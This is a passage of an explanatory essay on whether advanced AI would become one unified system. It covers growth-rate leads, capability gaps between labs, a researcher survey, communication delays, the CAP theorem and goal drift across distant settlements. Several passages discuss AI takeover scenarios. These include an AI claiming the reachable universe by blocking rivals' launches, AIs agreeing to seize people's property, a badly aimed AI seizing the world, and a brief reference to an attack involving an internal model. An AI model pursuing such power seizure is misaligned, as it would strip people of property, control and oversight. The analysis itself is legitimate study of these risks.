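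To outgrow all the others, a system needs a lasting advantage in its growth rate, not just a head start. If everyone's resources grow by 40 per cent a year, a system that begins with 20 per cent of the total will always have 20 per cent. If its own resources grow by 60 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 40, it will pass half of the total after a little over ten years. It has to keep that advantage while its rivals study what it does and try to do the same.

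Hanson doubted that a system could grow faster than everyone else by relying on itself. In an essay reprinted in the debate, he argued that people who imagine the future tend to make its factories, colonies and AI projects far too independent. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade improve more. A leader that cut itself off to protect its secrets would lose the benefit of everyone else's inventions. It could avoid some of that loss by selling access to its AI while hiding how it worked. AI companies already do this when they let customers query a model but keep its weights private. Customers help fund the next model without learning how to build it, although rivals can learn something by imitating the current model's answers.

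Expansion into space could make a modest advantage permanent. A distant settlement with a long time to prepare would probably be very hard to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep what it took. Millidge points out that one AI could leave its rivals alive on Earth and still gain almost all of the reachable universe by preventing them from launching anything. It might do this by controlling most of the energy collected around the Sun. But he estimates that a new settlement in a distant galaxy would take thousands or even millions of years to become impossible to dislodge, and the leader would have to keep blocking launches for that long. The distances would also make it hard for the leader to govern its own settlements.

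### How large the leads are now

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year no other company had a model that was clearly as good. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another repeatedly. In November 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place from OpenAI on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. In late 2026 the three companies are still so close that the leader depends on the test and can change within weeks.

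The best models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they trailed by about a year. In October 2025, using its index, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't show that the gap shrank fourfold, and tests can miss weaknesses that users notice. Still, if capability doubles every three months, a three-month lead makes the leader only twice as capable, and it would need more than that to overpower even two equal rivals together.

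A company's lead may be larger than its public releases show. It can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. An index of released models would have left out the internal OpenAI model behind most of the July attack. If an AI became very good at speeding up AI research, its owner would have a stronger reason to keep it private, so published rankings would become less reliable just when a decisive lead was most likely. Close competition so far is therefore good evidence that ideas have spread quickly, but weaker evidence that they will continue to.

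### What researchers told Emerj

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, Emerj, a company that sells research and advice about AI to businesses, asked 32 AI researchers with PhDs whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will stay fragmented | 58% |
| AI will unite | 21% |
| Neither, or both | 21% |

The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was competition between companies and countries. One respondent thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google or Russia. Others said that independent minds can communicate without merging, or that different jobs need different kinds of intelligence. Among those who expected unity, some thought that sharing data and methods would benefit everyone, and others thought that the largest companies would drive out the rest.

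The result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Emerj does not explain how it chose its respondents, one of whom was Hanson, and it acknowledges that the sample is small. The percentages don't fit 32 people, but they would fit 24 answers divided 14, 5 and 5. The article is undated, but it refers to the introduction of 5G phone networks as current news, so the interviews probably took place before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

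The answers are consistent with the lead formula. None of the respondents who expected AI to improve by a slow "intelligence creep" thought it would unite, and most of those who thought it would unite expected superhuman AI to arrive early.

### The dangers of having many systems

A world without a single winner could still be bad for people. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* supposes that Hanson is right and that many organisations develop AI together in peace. People might still have to live off what they own instead of their work, as in the earlier example of parts and reports. Hanson thinks they could live well this way if the law protected their property. The essay's counterexample is that farming peoples displaced nomads by force, regardless of any claim the nomads had to the land.

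Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2008. He argued that people would look like defenceless statues to a fast machine and contribute nothing, so all the AIs would gain by agreeing to take what people had. Hanson thought this agreement would be harder than it sounds, because the AIs would depend on laws to keep the peace among themselves and could not easily destroy one group of owners without making every other owner feel unsafe. That is a real deterrent, but European settlers in North America still took land from the people who already lived there while enforcing contracts and land titles among themselves.

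Competition could also weaken good intentions. Suppose two AIs begin with equal resources. One spends part of its income on helping people and grows by 45 per cent a year, while the other spends nothing on them and grows by 50 per cent. After 50 years the second would have more than five times as much as the first. Millidge is more hopeful, because competition also rewards groups whose members cooperate, and he thinks many human values began this way. Readers of his talk objected that machines could cooperate with one another and leave people out. One compared them to corporations, which make agreements and have reputations, although a world of only corporations would be dead.

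Having many systems gives developers more than one chance. If the first powerful AI turns out to have bad goals, they can learn from it before they build the second, and well-behaved systems can help contain it. Developers would have no second chance if a single system had already taken control.

The belief that a lead could be decisive is dangerous even if it is false. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AI as capable as people, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A government that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to cut safety work and, if it thinks it is losing, to attack before the gap widens. Hanson warned in 2008 that treating a technology as a total war can cause one, and that an AI project which announced a plan to take over the world would invite attack even if the plan had no chance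 of succeeding.

Better defences would reduce that fear. But Millidge notes that secure computers and strong rivals, which would make it harder for an AI with bad goals to seize the world, would make it equally hard for one with good goals to stop the first from trying again.

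## What distance does to a single network

A system that absorbed or defeated all its rivals would still have to stay unified as it grew. No signal can travel faster than light, even using entanglement, so messages between distant parts always take time to arrive. The parts can stay connected despite any delay, but delay makes it harder for them to share knowledge and remain under single control. How much harder depends on how fast the parts think.

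### Delay measured in thoughts

What matters is how much thinking one part can do while it waits to hear from another:

delay in thoughts = (distance ÷ signal speed) × thoughts per second

A delay therefore feels a thousand times longer to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster.

| Distance | Delay one way | As felt by a mind 1,000 times faster than ours | As felt by a mind a million times faster |
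|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Across a building 100 metres wide | 0.5 microseconds | 0.5 milliseconds | half a second |
| To the far side of the Earth, by fibre | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 28 hours |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | about 21 minutes | 15 days |
| To Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days | 6 to 42 years |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

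A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way message. If a copy in Spain thought a million times faster than a person and asked a copy in New Zealand for advice, it would wait the equivalent of more than two days for a reply.

Slow minds can be much bigger than fast ones. The fastest nerve signals cross a brain in about a millisecond. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, and a signal in fibre about 200. So a network that thought at a human pace could spread over a region the size of Belgium and still be about as closely integrated as a brain. Sandberg (1999) used a looser standard in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. He noted that the human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, and calculated that a mind with our pace could stretch across 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down.

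The size limit shrinks as thinking speeds up. By Sandberg's standard, a mind a thousand times faster than ours could be at most 30 kilometres across, and one a million times faster at most 30 metres. So a tightly integrated mind could be as big as the Earth, but not if it thought a million times faster than a person.

### Computers the size of planets

Sandberg also sketched three enormous computers that the laws of physics seem to allow. The last column below shows how many basic steps a component could perform while a signal crossed the machine.

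| Design | Form | Time for a signal to cross | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres | a few hundredths of a second | 4×10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | a swarm of machines around the Sun, at the Earth's distance | about 11 minutes | 7×10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | a sphere of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, with a radius of about 100 kilometres | under a millisecond | 3×10²⁰ |

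Chronos is by far the smallest of the three, but its components are so fast that it is also the most divided. Components in Zeus can stay synchronised only if they are within a third of a millimetre of each other. Zeus is nearly all cabling, with its processors in a surface layer 1,350 metres thick.

Heat makes the problem worse, because a compact machine has shorter delays but is harder to cool. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, objected that a computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all the power of a star. He preferred a "Matrioshka brain", a set of computing shells nested around the star like Russian dolls, which would have more surface for releasing heat but much longer delays.

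Running the machine more slowly makes it easier to cool, but not more unified. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considered a type of circuit whose heat output falls a thousandfold when its speed drops to 3 per cent of its original value. A computer made of these circuits could be 1,000 times wider without overheating. The region that stays in step would become only about 32 times wider, so the machine would contain some 32,000 times as many separate regions.

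### When the link fails

Engineers who run databases in several cities already have to deal with parts that can't always reach one another. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed a limit on what such systems can do, now known as the CAP theorem, which Gilbert and Lynch (2012) review in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. The letters stand for three properties:

- *Consistency*: every answer is one that a single central computer, handling all requests in order, could have given.
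- *Availability*: every request eventually gets an answer.
- *Partition tolerance*: the system keeps its promises even when a network failure cuts it into groups that can't exchange messages.

Suppose that computers in Iceland and New Zealand keep a shared record of a rocket's bookings, and the link between them fails. Someone in Iceland books the rocket for a telescope. A minute later, someone in New Zealand asks whether the rocket is free. The New Zealand computer has received the same messages as it would have if nobody had made a booking. If it reports that the rocket is free, the system has lost consistency, and the rocket may be booked twice. If it waits for the link to return, it may wait for ever, and the system has lost availability. A superintelligence might guess correctly most of the time, but it couldn't guarantee a correct answer, because news of the booking can't reach New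 Zealand while the link is down.

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that a system can be both consistent and available until a partition occurs, so the common summary of the theorem as "pick any two" of the three properties is misleading. Abadi (2012), in *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design*, describes a second trade-off, between consistency and speed, that has influenced several well-known databases more directly. If a computer on Mars had to check with Earth before every answer, each answer would take between 6 and 44 minutes even with a perfect link. Gilbert and Lynch add that a message that arrives late enough is effectively lost. Distance alone would therefore affect a very fast mind much like a permanent network failure.

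Reaching agreement can take longer still. If up to *f* computers might crash, the others need *f* + 1 rounds of messages to be sure of agreeing, even when every message arrives on time. A group with computers on Earth and Mars that allowed for two crashes would need three rounds, or 66 minutes when Mars is farthest from Earth.

When a network splits, many systems let the side with most of the computers keep working and stop the other side. Google's Chubby, which other Google programs use to coordinate their work, runs as long as more than half of its servers are working. If most of a system's computers were on Earth, this rule would prevent those on Mars from making joint decisions whenever they lost contact with Earth. Contact is already interrupted about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between the two planets and NASA stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for about two weeks.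 Relay stations could keep a link open, but a factory with a coolant leak couldn't wait 44 minutes for instructions from Earth.

### Why distant parts get their own authority

Designers usually respond by letting each site make its own decisions. Gilbert and Lynch describe hierarchical systems in which nearby computers work together closely, while answers at the worldwide level may be slower or less consistent. They also give the example of an airline that sells seats from several offices. Each office can safely use old figures when the plane is nearly empty, and needs current ones only as the plane fills. A central system could similarly set a yearly budget of metal and energy for a local system on Mars, which would need to consult it only when the budget ran low.

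Brains delegate too, as when your hand pulls away from a hot pan before you feel any pain. Sandberg argues that the fast, lower parts of the brain handle most tasks and the slower, higher parts step in when necessary, yet the mind still experiences itself as one. He suggests that much larger minds could use more such levels. In the later post he adds that a whole civilisation might find the universe moving at a comfortable speed even if it seemed frozen to individual members.

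The comparison is imperfect, however, because a reflex has one narrow job and makes no plans. The local parts of a superintelligence might each be more intelligent than all of humanity, and they would have years of their own time to think between messages from the centre.

Human empires had to rely on distant deputies of this sort. Around 1800, a letter from London to the East India Company's governor-general in Calcutta took about six months. The company's directors wanted profit and mostly opposed expensive wars. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought several anyway and greatly enlarged the company's territory and its debts. The directors eventually got him recalled, but the company kept most of the land.

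### Cannell on divergence

Parts of a network that make their own decisions also learn separately, which makes them less alike. In *Subjective Relativity Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from about 2011, Cannell argued that this would break up a civilisation of fast minds. When news travelled on foot, groups invented new words and customs faster than they could pass them on, so dialects became languages. Proto-Indo-European split into languages as different as Hindi and English within about 6,000 years. Cannell thinks the telephone and the internet recently reversed this trend by making messages quick compared with human thought.

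Faster minds would face communication delays like those of earlier eras. Cannell compares an Earth populated by minds a million times faster than ours to the Roman Empire, or to America before the telegraph. He thinks singletons, world governments and even modern markets would be unlikely or impossible if minds ran a billion times faster than ours. At that speed, a message to the far side of the Earth would take more than three subjective years, about as long as Magellan's expedition took to sail around the world.

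The Roman comparison suggests that unity could survive the millionfold case. Rome governed Egypt for centuries even though letters from Rome often took weeks to arrive, whereas a message across this imaginary Earth would take 28 subjective hours. The billionfold case is a stronger objection to unity, but it needs hardware far beyond anything that exists.

Several readers objected that impatience is a human trait and that a machine could simply wait. If it needed a reply from the other side of the world, it could pause until the reply came, or run more slowly all the time. This is a good answer for a system without rivals. A system with rivals would fall behind whenever it paused, so competition would push it towards speeds at which its parts diverge. Even without rivals, every part would have to keep to the slow pace, and one that secretly ran faster would gain years of extra thinking.

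### Ćirković's compact civilisations

One way to avoid these delays is not to spread out. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, compares two simplified models of an advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" expands from star to star for as long as it can. A "city-state" stays around its own star, or close to it, and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, thinks the second model is closer to what most postbiological civilisations would do, for several reasons:

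- Delay, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilisation less efficient beyond a certain size.
- The urge to fill new territory comes from natural selection, which postbiological minds would have left behind.
- Travel between stars will probably always be expensive, and conquest more so.
- The forces needed to hold an empire could also be turned against its own citizens.
- Astronomers have found no sign of an interstellar empire, although many planets are much older than the Earth.

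A city-state would have enough energy for a very long time. Nuclear fusion in a star converts less than 1 per cent of its mass into energy, and Ćirković notes that the gravity of the dead star left behind could supply at least ten times as much. In an earlier paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury argue that such civilisations would care more about cold than about territory. The Landauer limit on computing energy is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin could in principle do the same work with a hundredth of the energy it would need at 300 kelvin. Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy, but not too far, because matter becomes scarcer farther out.

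The argument about motives is less convincing than the one about delay. A machine doesn't need an inherited urge to expand if its goals can use more matter and energy, and most goals can. Ćirković also argues only about what is typical, and a single exception could fill the galaxy. A reader raised this objection to Cannell, who also expected civilisations to turn inwards. The empty sky fits Ćirković's view and the absence of other civilisations equally well.

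Even if Ćirković is right, a city-state isn't necessarily one mind. Uranos stays around a single star, but its 11-minute delay would feel like about 21 years to minds a million times faster than ours. And in a galaxy of separate city-states, each would be an independent power.

### Sharing a goal without staying in touch

Defenders of the one-network claim can reply that a system doesn't need constant contact if all its parts have the same goal. Gilbert and Lynch note that the CAP theorem doesn't apply to a service that only reports a constant, such as π to 100 decimal places, because every computer can give the right answer without contacting the others. A fixed goal could be such a constant. The first system could send it out with self-replicating machines, and every settlement would build it into whatever it made. The settlements would then share goals without being under single control,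 which could still be enough for a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Accidental copying errors would not be a serious problem. Suppose 100 billion settlements each copied the goal once a second for a billion years, and every copy was damaged. With the 256-bit checksum described earlier, the chance that even one of those errors went unnoticed would be about 3 in 10⁵⁰. A checksum doesn't stop deliberate changes, since a settlement that wanted a new goal could calculate a new checksum for it. But a settlement that still had the old goal would usually have no reason to do that.

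Settlements that have exact copies of the goal may still apply it differently. Suppose every settlement has the instruction "protect living things". One finds microbes under the ice of a moon, decides that they count, and stops mining. Another finds self-copying crystals, decides that they don't count, and grinds them up for metal. When the two learn of each other's decisions, each may think that the other has betrayed the goal, although the text is identical in both places. Something similar has happened within one country. The US Constitution has guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that racial segregation was compatible with those words, and in 1954 that segregated schools were not.

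Each decision also affects later ones, because a system learns from its own past cases. In today's neural networks, goals and knowledge share the same weights, so a settlement that kept learning might also change its goals without anyone editing them.

A designer could try to prevent this by giving every settlement an identical judge, a model with fixed weights that rules on every difficult case. All the judges would give the same answer to the same question. But the settlements would ask different questions, each using concepts it had developed since it separated from the others. Eventually, a judge might not understand the question, or a much more capable system might easily mislead it. Updating the judges would fix that, but every copy would need the same updates, which brings back the communication delay.

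So shared goals can outlast regular contact, and they probably last longest when they are simple. "Make as many paperclips as possible" leaves much less to interpret than "help people to flourish". Unfortunately, a system with crude goals might therefore stay unified over greater distances than one with goals we would like.

### Earth, the solar system and the galaxy

On Earth, distance is not a strong objection to any of the four meanings of "one network". A worldwide system could think at a human pace as one fairly well integrated mind. A faster one would need local parts, as share trading already does. One of Cannell's readers points out that trading computers react so quickly that they can't usefully query similar machines more than a few kilometres away, because prices change before the reply arrives. Regulators can still set rules for all these computers. Single control of the Earth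 likewise requires only that the centre can correct its parts before they do something irreversible.

Control from a single centre would have to be looser across the solar system. A centre on Earth could set budgets and goals for Mars and check the results, but Mars would run its own mines and deal with its own emergencies. If the machines thought at human speed, this would be easier to manage than the East India Company was, since a reply would take less than an hour instead of a year. If they thought a million times faster, a local system could have decades of thinking time to develop plans the centre knew nothing about. The system could remain a single integrated mind only by slowing down. By Sandberg's standard, a mind spanning the Earth's orbit, which is 300 million kilometres across, would have to think 10,000 times more slowly than a person, so one second's worth of thought would take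 nearly three hours.

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. A mind that size would need roughly a million years for one second's worth of thought. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would have done less than four hours' worth of thinking by now. Sandberg notes that wormholes, tunnels that would connect distant parts of space, could remove the delay, but nobody knows whether they can exist. Without them, a galactic civilisation could share at most its goals and some very old knowledge. Its centre could not enforce those goals either. If a settlement 1,000 light years away abandoned them, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the centre, and any response would take at least another 1,000 to reach the settlement. Only neighbours that still held the original goals could act sooner, and they would have to decide for themselves what those goals required.
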